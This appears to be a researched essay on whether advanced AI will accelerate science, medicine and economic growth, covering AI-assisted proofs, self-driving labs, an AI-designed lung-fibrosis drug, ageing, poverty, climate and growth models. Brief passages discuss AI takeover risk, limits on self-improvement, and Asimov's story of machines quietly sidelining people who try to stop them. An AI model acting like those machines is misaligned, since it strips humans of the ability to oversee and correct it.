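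Some theoretical physics can be checked in the same way. In OpenAI's *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice*, the physicist Nathaniel Craig describes working with GPT-6 Astra on a more precise mathematical definition of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces. Astra helped him turn the idea into a detailed proof, which other physicists can check without a particle accelerator. They would need new measurements to choose between rival theories of undiscovered particles, so Amodei's point about missing data would apply there.

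Clark argues that progress in mathematics, biology and robotics has a common cause, since in most cases researchers use the same few frontier models. A better model could therefore help many fields at once, but the fields would still differ in how long it takes to test an idea. Williams also thinks the intelligence needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis may not carry over very far beyond mathematics and coding.

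### Experiments run by AI

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. A robot scientist called Adam was already forming and testing hypotheses about yeast genes in 2009, according to *Embodied Science Agents* (2026). The paper argues that newer systems reason better but are less connected to the physical side of experiments.

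*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) tested such an agent. Within limits set by people, the agent submitted samples for chemical analysis, interpreted the measurements, noticed failed experiments and ranked a set of oxidants, chemicals that drive a type of reaction. In a simulation that replayed stored results, the agent chose which samples to measure next and found the highest-yield reaction conditions after about seven measurements, compared with an average of 14.5 when samples were measured in random order.

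If AI could halve the number of experiments in the ten-year project above, the project would run 17 times as fast instead of 9. But chemists don't choose their measurements at random, so the agent's advantage over a good chemist is probably smaller than its advantage over random selection. The agent also chose among samples from reactions that had already taken place, so it reduced the number of measurements but not the time the reactions took.

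Laboratory results are also harder to check than proofs. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that makes inorganic materials, became famous in 2023 for the claim that it had produced 43 new ones. According to *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), a correction in the journal *Nature* narrowed the claim to say only that A-Lab made the compounds it set out to make, judged by revised criteria for identifying them. The paper dates the correction to 2026, whereas OpenAI's sign error was discovered within a day. Measurements are noisy, so researchers have to repeat them, and they may still disagree about what a sample contains.

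An AI system's mistakes are also more serious when it controls laboratory robots than when it writes text. A wrong command can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or endanger people, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out. Laboratories therefore have good reason to keep people involved, which limits how fast they can work. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) reports that AI can automate much of research apart from the experiments. Even in most self-driving laboratories, a person decides whether a proposed set of experiments is feasible and worth doing.

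Good scores on tests of laboratory skill may not carry over to new work either. *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize* (2026) found this for agents that operate microscopes. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a benchmark of 100 everyday laboratory tasks. Such tests measure whether an agent can do the work, but an agent that can do it might still not help a laboratory make discoveries faster.

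None of these studies followed a laboratory long enough to see whether it made more discoveries per year. The results in mathematics show that AI can greatly speed up research that consists almost entirely of thinking and checking. The case for a tenfold speed-up in the other sciences still relies mainly on arguments like those made by Amodei and by MacAskill and Moorhouse. Those arguments depend on how many experiments better thinking can make unnecessary.

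## Would faster technology solve humanity's problems?

Discoveries alone wouldn't end disease, poverty and other old problems, though many proponents of the Singularity thesis expect faster technology to do so. Doctors have to test a cure on patients and be able to supply it before most people can benefit, and some problems persist for decades after people have found a solution.

### What proponents have promised

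The table lists the main promises and the conditions that came with them.

| Promise | Date | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2024: medicine adds more than a year to people's lives every year | By 2030 | Researchers apply AI to medicine |
| Kurzweil, 2024: food becomes much cheaper and housing shortages end | Late 2020s | Vertical farms and 3D printing spread |
| Kurzweil, 2024: a standard of living that now seems luxurious becomes cheap | 2030s | AI makes goods abundant |
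| Amodei, 2024: most diseases and mental illnesses end, and people live to 150 | Five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives | Everything goes right |
| Amodei, 2024: poor countries become richer than rich countries are now | A hope for the same period | Companies and governments make a strong effort |
| Altman, 2024: people fix the climate, found a space colony and discover "all of physics" | "Eventually" | Nearly limitless intelligence and abundant energy |
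| Altman, December 2026: the common cold ends, and nanobots and space elevators may become possible | No firm date | Huge computing power and some kind of data feedback loop |

Kurzweil made his promises in *The Singularity Is Nearer*. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) reports that he called the 2030 milestone "longevity escape velocity" and thought the first person to live to 1,000 may already have been born. He also expected people in the 2030s to arrange matter atom by atom to print clothing, solar panels, hot meals and human organs. According to Kovnat's (2024) summary of the book in *Human 2.0*, he said AI would help solve ageing within five to ten years, between 2029 and 2034.

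Some of Kurzweil's earlier promises of this kind have failed. The science journalist Adam Becker lists several in *Machines of Loving Grace*, his critical account of Kurzweil. In 2009 Kurzweil claimed that by 2024 technology could return him to a biological age of forty. In 2005 he expected machines in the 2020s to build almost any product from cheap raw materials, molecule by molecule, and thought this would help end poverty and clean up the environment. Nobody has built such a machine, though the decade has three years left.

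In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei expected doctors to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, reduce both cancer cases and cancer deaths by 95 per cent or more, cure most genetic diseases and prevent Alzheimer's. If powerful AI arrived in 2026, the earliest date he thought possible, all this might happen between 2031 and 2036. He called the list a guess made without a rigorous method.

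Amodei reasoned that scientists without AI would probably learn to cure or prevent most mental illness within a century, so with AI they might do it in five to ten years. He suspected that better mental health would also ease some problems that look political or economic. But he didn't expect peace and good government to follow from all this progress. "Humans are still a threat to each other", he wrote, even in a world with much less disease and poverty.

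*Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’* (Morris, 2024) quotes Altman's promises from that year, which were to come true "incrementally". He was bolder about the common cold in the December 2026 podcast. Sanders reports that he predicted people looking back in 20 or 30 years won't believe how bad life is now, and that catching a cold at a party and feeling horrible for five days "will feel unimaginable". He mentioned nanobots and space elevators only as examples of what future models might make feasible. In the Chinese translation, 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026), he added that the order in which inventions arrive may be very hard to predict. He also admitted that experts disagree widely about how much AI can speed up biology.

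### Three meanings of "solved"

People call a problem solved when a solution is known, when the solution is available to those who need it, or when the problem is gone. Many years can pass between these stages. Edward Jenner showed in 1796 that inoculation with cowpox protects against smallpox, but smallpox went on to kill millions more people, and the World Health Organization did not declare it eradicated until 1980.

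Faster research mainly brings forward the date when a solution is known. The table shows what each meaning would require for four problems that proponents mention.

| Problem | A solution is known when | It is available when | The problem has gone when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease | A trial shows that a drug stops or reverses the scarring | Patients everywhere can get the drug and afford it | Hardly anyone becomes disabled or dies from it |
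| Ageing | Trials show that a treatment keeps health from declining with age | Ordinary people can get the treatment for as long as they need it | Old people are as healthy as young ones |
| Poverty | Governments know which policies reliably make a poor country rich | Poor countries have the money and institutions to carry them out | Everyone can afford food, housing and medical care |
| Climate change | Engineers can supply enough clean energy and take carbon dioxide out of the air | Countries can afford to do both on a large scale | Warming has stopped and the damage no longer grows |

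### A drug found with AI

Rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is further along in development than any other drug created with generative AI. The disease scars and stiffens the lungs until patients can hardly breathe. About 5 million people have it, and half of patients die within two to four years of diagnosis, according to the trade publication Respiratory Therapy. Existing drugs slow the disease but don't reverse it.

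The company behind the drug, Insilico Medicine, used AI to search for proteins that might drive the disease. At the end of 2019 it settled on one called TNIK, then used AI to design a molecule that blocks it. In *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026), the chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, said the company's fastest projects have taken 9 to 18 months to go from nothing to a molecule worth developing. "But after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic", he said.

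Rentosertib is an AI-designed drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a lung disease. In an early trial, patients who took 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air after twelve weeks than before, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in July. Patients who took a placebo lost 20.3 millilitres, according to PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial*. This is encouraging because IPF normally only gets worse. But twelve weeks is too short to show whether patients live longer, and *AI Meets IPF* notes that several other drugs for the disease have failed in late trials over the past decade.

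The late-stage trial of rentosertib began in September 2026, when Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had received a dose. If the trial goes well, approval will follow three to four years later. According to Proffitt, the company plans to enrol the last of 320 patients by November 2028, treat each for a year, report results in December 2029 and win approval in September 2030.

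By that timetable, the drug will take ten years and nine months to get from the choice of TNIK to approval. Suppose that 18 months of that time went into designing it. If a much better AI had designed it instantly, approval would come in March 2029 instead of September 2030, and the whole project would be only 1.16 times as fast.

A better AI could save more time if it also shortened the trials. Proffitt reports that the company expects to need about 50 hospitals or clinics. Each has to find only one patient every four months for the trial to enrol 320 in 26 months, so more sites or a better way of finding patients would speed up enrolment a great deal. The year of treatment is harder to shorten, because lung scarring progresses slowly.

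Amodei argues that trials take so long mainly because most drugs barely work. A small benefit is hard to tell from chance, so researchers need many patients. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 after nine months, and he thinks two would have been enough. A vaccine trial during a pandemic is an imperfect comparison, since many participants are exposed to the virus within weeks. But if AI can design drugs that clearly reverse the scarring, researchers could detect the benefit with fewer patients. Companies could also test many drugs at once.

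Approval would make rentosertib available to some patients, though not necessarily to all 5 million. If the drug stops new scars without removing old ones, patients diagnosed late will stay disabled, and others will keep falling ill. Still, Amodei points out that drugs usually reach wide use once they exist, whereas people have held back other technologies that work, such as nuclear power. Of the four problems, faster science would do the most to solve disease.

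### Ageing

Ageing is much harder to study than a lung disease. If a treatment let a fifty-year-old live to 150, proving it directly would take a century. Amodei thinks the most important missing tool may be a biological marker of ageing that a drug can't improve without slowing ageing itself. Without one, researchers could still run large trials on old people. An adult's yearly risk of dying roughly doubles every eight years, so if a drug stopped ageing at 75, 83-year-olds who had taken it would die at about half the usual rate.

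Amodei argues that a lifespan of 150 would continue an old trend. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 years during the twentieth century, so another century of progress might double it again. But he acknowledges that most of that gain came from preventing early deaths, especially among children. An eighty-year-old who survives cancer gains far fewer years than the seventy a child may gain by surviving an infection, because heart disease or dementia is likely to follow. The trend is therefore weak evidence about ageing. His more relevant evidence is that some drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 per cent, and that some turtles live for 200 years. These examples suggest that biology sets no fixed limit at the present human lifespan, but not that anyone will soon know how to extend it.

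Kurzweil's date is less plausible than Amodei's. A rise in life expectancy of 35 years in a century is about four months per year. To reach longevity escape velocity by 2030, medicine would have to add years three times as fast, and nearly all the gains would have to come from adults living longer. New drugs couldn't contribute much unless they were already in late trials, since even rentosertib, which Insilico began work on in 2019, won't win approval until 2030.

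Zhavoronkov ultimately aims to treat ageing as a whole. Insilico chose TNIK partly because of its links to "ageing clocks", which estimate a person's biological age from molecules in the body, and he thinks it could play a part in more than 60 conditions. The new trial will collect data on patients' proteins that may show whether he is right. For now he says only that TNIK "looks like a longevity target to us" and that proving it will take many more experiments. Rentosertib has a promising early result against lung disease, but nobody has yet shown that it slows ageing.

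### Poverty

Many countries have gone from poor to rich, so the solution to poverty is known at least in outline. The difficulty is making it available. Amodei notes that economic output per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. The African figure would have to grow by about 44 per cent a year to pass the present American one in ten years. At 10 per cent a year, which few countries have sustained for long, it would take 38 years.

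Amodei was less confident about poverty than about disease. Corruption and poverty reinforce each other, and some people refuse effective treatments because they distrust them. He also doubted that an AI could plan a whole economy well, or that governments should let it. He still expected AI to help, because intelligence seems to have improved the decisions that wiped out diseases and made poor countries rich. But he was only "hopeful, though not confident" about growth in poor countries, and said it would be a terrible moral failure if AI enriched only those who are already rich.

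Kurzweil relies on falling prices instead. Consider a family that spends six of its ten dollars a day on food. If the price of food fell by nine-tenths, the family would have another $5.40 a day for other things, without any government action. This is a strong argument for abundance, but it has gaps. Many of the world's poorest people are farmers, who would earn less for what they sell. Low prices don't help someone with no income, which matters if AI also takes over people's jobs. 3D printing can make a house cheaper to build without making the land cheaper.

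Kurzweil expected nanotechnology to make goods so cheap, but that is also doubtful. The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2003 that molecules don't react as an engineer wants just because a machine pushes them together. Fraser Stoddart, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on molecular machines, told Becker that shrinking ordinary factory machinery to molecular scale "just makes no sense", though he expects doctors to use other kinds of molecular machine. But ordinary robots and cheaper energy could also make goods much cheaper, so the case for abundance doesn't depend on nanotechnology.

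### Climate change

Most of the technology needed to limit climate change already exists. Becker told Takver (2026), in *Tech Billionaires’ AI Space Empire Fantasies*, that solar power and other renewables are cheaper and more reliable than ever. He told Hendrix (2025), in *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, that some technology is still missing, such as a way to pull carbon out of the air, but that climate change is fundamentally "a problem of political persuasion".

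Better technology can reduce the need for persuasion. If clean power costs less than power from a new coal plant, a company that needs a new plant will choose clean power even if it does not care about the climate. Clean power has to be cheaper still before the owner of an existing coal plant will close it, because the owner has already paid for the plant and now pays mainly for fuel. AI might help engineers reach that price.

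Faster technology could make it cheaper to remove carbon dioxide from the air, but nobody would profit from doing it unless someone paid. Removing ten billion tonnes a year would cost $5 trillion at $500 a tonne and $500 billion at $50. Governments would agree to the lower price more easily, but the work would still depend on their agreement.

Becker's angriest criticism is that promises about AI fixing the climate give technology companies an excuse to burn fossil fuels now, for instance in the gas plants that power their data centres. He told Takver that Altman had suggested in 2023 building a superintelligent AI and then asking it to fix the climate, which Becker compared to having three wishes. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, argued that the world would miss its climate goals anyway and should use the energy to develop AI.

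Schmidt's plan is a gamble because the extra carbon dioxide stays in the air even if AI fails to reduce emissions later. The plan makes sense only if AI cuts later emissions by more than it adds now. That is possible, but it depends on the kind of political decisions that Schmidt thinks the world is too disorganised to make.

### Problems that are not short of inventions

In *More Everything Forever*, Becker makes the same argument about inequality and the danger of nuclear war, calling them "social problems requiring social solutions" that more energy, technology or intelligence is unlikely to solve. Aviva Chomsky made a similar case about the climate in an interview with Robinson (2022), *Aviva Chomsky on why “Science isn’t Enough” to Address Climate Change*, which also dealt with the political and economic changes needed to prevent the worst suffering.

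Becker also doubts that human-level AI is coming soon, though the mathematical proofs of 2026 have made that view harder to hold. But his objection doesn't depend on that doubt. He told Hendrix that even if a superintelligence appeared within four years, there would be no sign that it could solve climate change. He said it could do so only by taking over the world.

A superintelligence could make some political problems easier to solve. It could make clean energy so cheap that nobody would want coal. Many conflicts are about scarce things, and they might be easier to settle if there were plenty for everyone. An AI might also help directly, for example by finding a treaty that every side preferred to the present situation.

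But abundance has not reliably prevented war. The European powers that went to war in 1914 were among the richest countries that had ever existed, and Amodei recalls that people at the start of the twentieth century thought they had left war behind. He accepts that technology and economic growth tend to lead towards democracy and peace, but calls the trend "very loose". People also fight over power, status and particular pieces of land, which technology cannot make plentiful.

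If an AI tried to settle such conflicts itself, people might not like its method. Becker retells Isaac Asimov's 1950 story "The Evitable Conflict", in which machines run the world economy. When the machines discover that some people want to stop them, they quietly remove those people from positions where they could, without injuring anyone. The world gets peace and plenty, but people no longer decide their own future.

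Faster technology can also create new problems. For example, AI can find a flaw in a widely used code faster than the world can replace it. Sanders reports that in December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the Internet. The American authorities said there was no immediate and widespread threat to the public, but 凤凰网 reports that the National Security Agency called for the move to post-quantum encryption, which uses newer codes designed to withstand quantum computers, to speed up immediately. Eight technology companies brought forward their own deadlines for the change to the first half of 2027. Altman expects the move to be difficult.

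### Promises about an unpredictable future

According to the Singularity thesis, present models of the future will fail, so someone who believes it needs a separate argument to promise an end to disease. Vinge mostly avoided such promises. When people pressed him about life after the Singularity, he usually answered, "Why do you think I called it the Singularity?" Kurzweil replied that people can think abstractly enough to say something meaningful about what comes after it.

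A weak chess player can predict that a strong computer will win, even without knowing which moves it will make, because the player knows that engineers built the computer to win and that winning is possible. To predict in the same way that superintelligent machines will end disease, one would have to know that the machines will work towards it and that biology permits it. Biology probably permits an end to the common cold, but nobody knows whether it permits a person to live for 1,000 years.

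Amodei avoids the difficulty by predicting a less drastic change. He asks what human scientists would achieve in the next 50 to 100 years and assumes that AI will get them there sooner. He can only do this if our models of the future still work, so the benefits he promises would come from faster science rather than from a Singularity in Vinge's sense.

His predictions can therefore be compared with past trends. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 per cent a year. At that rate, they would fall by 87 per cent in 100 years and by 95 per cent in almost 150. By predicting a fall of 95 per cent or more, he therefore assumes that AI will do more than compress a century of ordinary progress. Part of the past decline came from people giving up smoking, which faster biological research wouldn't speed up.

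Altman offers less of an argument. He told his interviewers that it is hard to have a strong intuition about how quickly models much smarter than people will make discoveries, or whether to expect a hundred years' worth, a thousand or something else. This uncertainty fits his caution about space elevators better than his certainty about the common cold.

### Machines that do what people want

The promises also depend on the machines doing what people want. Good stated this condition in 1965, but Kurzweil expected the intelligence that comes out of the Singularity to have "great respect" for its biological heritage. Becker says Kurzweil's successors dispute this claim more than any of his others, and many of them fear that such machines would destroy humanity.

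By 2026 even the heads of the leading AI companies treated the question as open. Altman doubted that full recursive self-improvement would go well, and said in the December podcast that "things that we can't understand may also be harder for us to control". Forbes Australia reported that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told a Toronto audience in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

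In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei set aside the risks of AI and described what might happen if people overcame them. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called it "deeply unclear" whether humanity's social, political and technological systems are mature enough for the power they are about to receive. He worries about people as well as machines. A perfectly obedient AI would do what its owners want, and they might not want to share the benefits.

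Altman proposes limiting how far and how fast AI can improve itself. He thinks the limit could be temporary, because people will become smarter too. But it would also delay some of the inventions he predicts. If a limit delayed a cure for a disease from 2032 to 2036, patients whom the cure could have saved would die in those four years. Without the limit, people might lose control of AI, and then the cure might never arrive.

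This conflict is less severe for medicine than for space elevators. Insilico used AI far weaker than today's to find the target for rentosertib in 2019, and the drug's progress now depends on finding patients and clinics for trials. Governments could limit the most powerful AI systems and still speed up much of medicine by using existing systems and running trials faster.

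## Would the world economy accelerate?

Better technology lets people produce more in the same hours of work, so if technology in general sped up, economic growth should eventually speed up too. Yet American growth has stayed at about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, through the spread of electricity, cars and computers, according to Jones (2026) in *AI and Our Economic Future*. Kurzweil's argument implies that incomes should grow faster and faster as the Singularity approaches, but he has been reluctant to put a figure on this growth, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*.

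*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defined explosive growth as a rise in world output of more than 30 per cent a year. At 30 per cent, output doubles every 2.6 years, compared with every 23 years at 3 per cent, roughly the recent pace.

### The case for explosive growth

The world economy has sped up before. In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years and found three long periods of exponential growth. Output doubled about every 250,000 years while people lived by hunting, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years after industrialization.

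The move to farming made growth about 280 times as fast, and the move to industry about 60 times. Another jump in that range would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. Hanson's forecasts vary more than that. The paper's abstract mentions a doubling time of days, but his post from the same year, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, gives a range from one month to four years. Two past jumps are very little evidence about a third, and Hanson wrote that they suggest one only "weakly". The data are also uncertain, because Hanson inferred prehistoric output from population estimates.

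In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer offered a reason for the acceleration. He assumed that every person has the same small chance of inventing something that everyone else can then use. Before modern times, better technology mostly meant food for more people, and more people meant more inventions. A population twice as large therefore grew at twice the percentage rate. This gives the same kind of curve that von Foerster fitted to world population, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

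Kremer compared regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. By 1500 the connected lands of Europe, Asia and Africa had the most people and the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, then Australia, then Tasmania. His model predicts that order, but the regions also differed in crops, animals and climate, and there are too few regions to separate the effects of those differences from the effect of population.

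The feedback weakened when people in richer countries began to have fewer children, so extra output made people richer instead of increasing the population. Davidson argues that this can explain both the acceleration of the past 10,000 years and the steady growth of the past 150.

AI could restore the feedback, because a company can spend its income on chips and run more AI workers. Suppose machines could do all work, so that output rose in proportion to the stock of machines. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) provides typical values: the economy invests 20 per cent of its output each year, its capital (machines, buildings and software) is worth two and a half years of output, and 5 per cent of that capital wears out each year. Investment then adds 8 per cent to the capital and wear removes 5 per cent, so output grows by 3 per cent a year.

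With these values, copying workers produces only ordinary exponential growth. For growth to keep accelerating, the machines have to keep improving as well as multiplying. If better technology doubles what each machine produces, the same share of output pays for new machines twice as fast, and investment alone makes the economy grow by 11 per cent a year. Another doubling raises that to 27 per cent.

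### Why the slowest work matters most

That calculation assumes that machines do everything. If people still have to do some of the work, growth depends on how easily producers can substitute other work for theirs, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is 0.5, a 10 per cent fall in the price of one kind of work relative to another leads producers to use only about 5 per cent more of it relative to the other.

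Suppose an economy has two equally important kinds of task, and x and y are the amounts of each that get done. With an elasticity of 0.5, output is

2/(1/x + 1/y)

If x and y are both 1, output is 1. The table shows how output changes if AI raises x while y stays at 1, and compares this with an economy where either kind of task can fully replace the other.

| Amount of x | Output if elasticity is 0.5 | Output if the tasks are perfect substitutes |
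|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 50.5 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited |

When x becomes infinite, output only doubles. A builder with unlimited architectural drawings still has to lay the bricks.

The limit of 2 doesn't account for the people who used to do the x tasks. If they were half the workforce and all moved to the y tasks, y would rise to 2 and output to 4. This is a large gain, but it happens only once, and afterwards output grows only as fast as people get better at the y tasks.

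Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in 2019. They concluded that the tasks machines can't do might limit growth however good the machines became, but that growth could still explode if AI completely took over production and research. Farming is an example of such a limit. American farms produce far more than they did a century ago with far fewer workers, but people want only so much food. Food became cheap, and farming is now about 1 per cent of the economy, so further gains on farms hardly affect total output.

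Jones and Tonetti give a general formula for what happens when machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes. Output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where s is the share of the economy's costs that those tasks account for now, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. The table applies it to three cases.

| Tasks that machines do with infinite productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
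|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of costs) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Half of all paid labour, as a rough figure for thinking work (33%) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Nearly everything (95%) | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti's main estimate of the elasticity is 0.3. With that value, infinitely productive thinking would make the United States only 19 per cent richer, not counting new inventions or whatever the displaced workers went on to produce. But the bottom row shows how much this result depends on the elasticity, which economists can estimate only from past automation.

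Jones and Tonetti also simulated growth over time in an economy where automation speeds up research. If machines keep improving at the rate they have across American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than they would be at constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Incomes then become infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

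In the simulations, growth explodes only after machines take over the last of the work. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for at least several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten class. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), an earlier version of the essay, Jones concludes that machines must take over the vast majority of such tasks before growth accelerates, though he still thinks an acceleration is "distinctly possible". Conversable Economist (2026) discusses his argument under the title *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*.

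In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor replies that automation will come much sooner than Jones is willing to imagine, and expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) also attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI companies to how seriously they take these bottlenecks. The two sides could agree on the formula and still disagree about how soon machines will do the remaining work, especially physical work. The mathematical proofs of 2026 do little to settle this, because a machine that can prove a theorem may still be unable to rewire a building.

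Forecasts for the next few years vary widely too. Jones and Tonetti cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimates that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, and Aghion and Simon Bunel, who put the figure at 0.7 in a reply to him.

Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* describes a much more optimistic calculation, which infers expected growth from investment. The five largest builders of data centres will spend about $755 billion in 2026, twice as much as in 2025. In the model, companies that invest this much must expect a boom large enough to raise average growth from 2 per cent to 7 per cent. But the companies could be wrong, and each may be spending partly because it fears that a rival will win the market.

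### What the statistics show

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, argued in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that the period of fast growth had already ended. Electric light, running water, engines and antibiotics transformed daily life between about 1870 and 1970, and each of those changes could happen only once. He estimated that total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labour and capital don't explain, rose about a third as fast after 1970 as in the previous fifty years. He expected output per hour to grow by about 1.2 per cent a year until 2040.

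William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, asked in 2021 what an economic singularity would look like in the data. In his main example, the number of workers stays constant, machines improve by 10 per cent a year, and the elasticity of substitution between workers and machines is 1.25. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, points out that growth in this example accelerates even though innovation never speeds up. Because machines can readily replace people, they take over a growing share of production, and their pace increasingly determines how fast the economy grows. The growth rate goes off the chart after about 70 years.

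Nordhaus looked for six signs of such a process:

- Capital can easily replace labour.
- Productivity growth is rising.
- Owners of capital receive a rising share of income.
- The stock of capital is growing faster than output.
- Information technology makes up a rising share of capital.
- Official statistics miss a growing amount of productivity growth.

Only the shares of capital and information technology clearly moved in the right direction, but so slowly that he put the singularity about a century away or more. He couldn't reliably distinguish the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour from 1, the value that separates his accelerating economy from a stagnating one. This doesn't contradict Jones and Tonetti's 0.3, which is the elasticity between tasks. If machines can take over whole tasks, capital can replace labour more easily than one task can replace another.

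His tests are better at showing whether an acceleration has begun than at dating it. He extended slow trends in a straight line, but in his own example growth stays ordinary for decades and then climbs steeply. Commenters in the forum thread *Are we approaching the singularity?* objected that he relied on data from a fairly short period and on strong assumptions about how technology works.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updates the tests, keeping three of Nordhaus's signs and adding others such as interest rates and energy use. On July 1, 2026, two of its twelve indicators showed strong evidence of a transformation, four showed mild evidence and six were neutral. The lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation".

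The two strong indicators were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. Output growth and productivity growth, the most direct indicators, were neutral. The lab compares recent values with each indicator's trend level in 2010, so a slow rise that began long before modern AI can still count as strong evidence.

Productivity figures published since then look better. Output per hour in American business outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on December 8. The table compares this with earlier periods. Its figure for the boom around 2000 comes from Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*.

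| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% |
| 1995 to 2004 | About 3% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| Third quarter of 2026 alone, annualised | 4.9% |

Gordon's forecast has so far been too pessimistic, but productivity growth over the past year is close to the average since 1947 and below that of the boom around 2000. Growth in the latest quarter was the fastest since a quarter in 2020, during the pandemic, and Syverson thinks that earlier jump was probably mostly a measurement error. Mutikani (2026) also notes in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* that productivity is volatile from one quarter to the next.

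Even at 4.9 per cent growth a year, output per hour would take 14 or 15 years to double. Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation starts with incomes growing by 4.2 per cent a year, so the past year's figures are closer to their slow simulation.

Economists also disagree about what has caused the improvement. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports that Erik Brynjolfsson, who runs the Stanford lab, sees the start of a "harvest phase". In his "J-curve", firms' measured productivity first falls while they spend time and money retraining staff and reorganising work. The gains come later. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* objects that the recent gains came from falling hours of work, whereas those of the 1990s came mainly from rising output. The newer figures weaken this objection, since output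 rose by 2.6 per cent in the year to the third quarter and hours rose slightly.

Software may have contributed more than recent AI to the acceleration in American productivity growth. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) reports that software accounts for about half of that growth and about half of its acceleration since 2017. ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, so chatbots can't have started the acceleration, though they may have prolonged it.

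The gains are also uneven. Productivity in manufacturing fell by 0.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter. An economy in which robots build robots would need rapid gains in manufacturing. The Stanford lab found no sign that electronics manufacturers were relying less on human labour.

Workers' share of business output fell to 52.7 per cent in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. This fits Nordhaus's test, which is whether capital's share is rising. If the rest of output counts as capital's share and that share rises by half a percentage point a year, it will reach 80 per cent around 2090. In his example, growth is clearly explosive by the time capital's share reaches that level.

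### New companies and more code

Stripe bases its claim that the singularity has begun on revenue as well as the rise in company formation. It told Kahn that the typical business that joined in 2026 had 50 per cent more revenue than the typical business that joined in 2025 had at the same stage. This is better evidence of growth than the number of sign-ups, because many new companies never sell anything.

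But revenue isn't the same as output. If a small company sells an AI service for $100 and pays an AI developer $80 to run it, the company adds only $20 to the economy. Stripe's customers also tend to sell online, where AI is likely to matter most, so they may not represent businesses in general.

Stripe's letter to investors also described a "quadrillion-dollar world", according to TechSpot's *Stripe says the "singularity" began eight months ago* (2026). The world economy now produces about 120 trillion dollars a year. It would reach a quadrillion in about 70 years at 3 per cent annual growth, or in eight years at 30 per cent. Stripe used the supposed turning point to argue for staying private, so it had a reason to present the figures dramatically.

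Programming provides a more direct test of whether faster work leads to more output. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code, before and after they began using AI. With AI agents added to earlier tools, developers recorded 180 per cent more code changes, but worked on only 50 per cent more projects and released only 30 per cent more software. The gap was even wider for lines of code, which chat assistants raised by 741 per cent, according to Quartz (2026).

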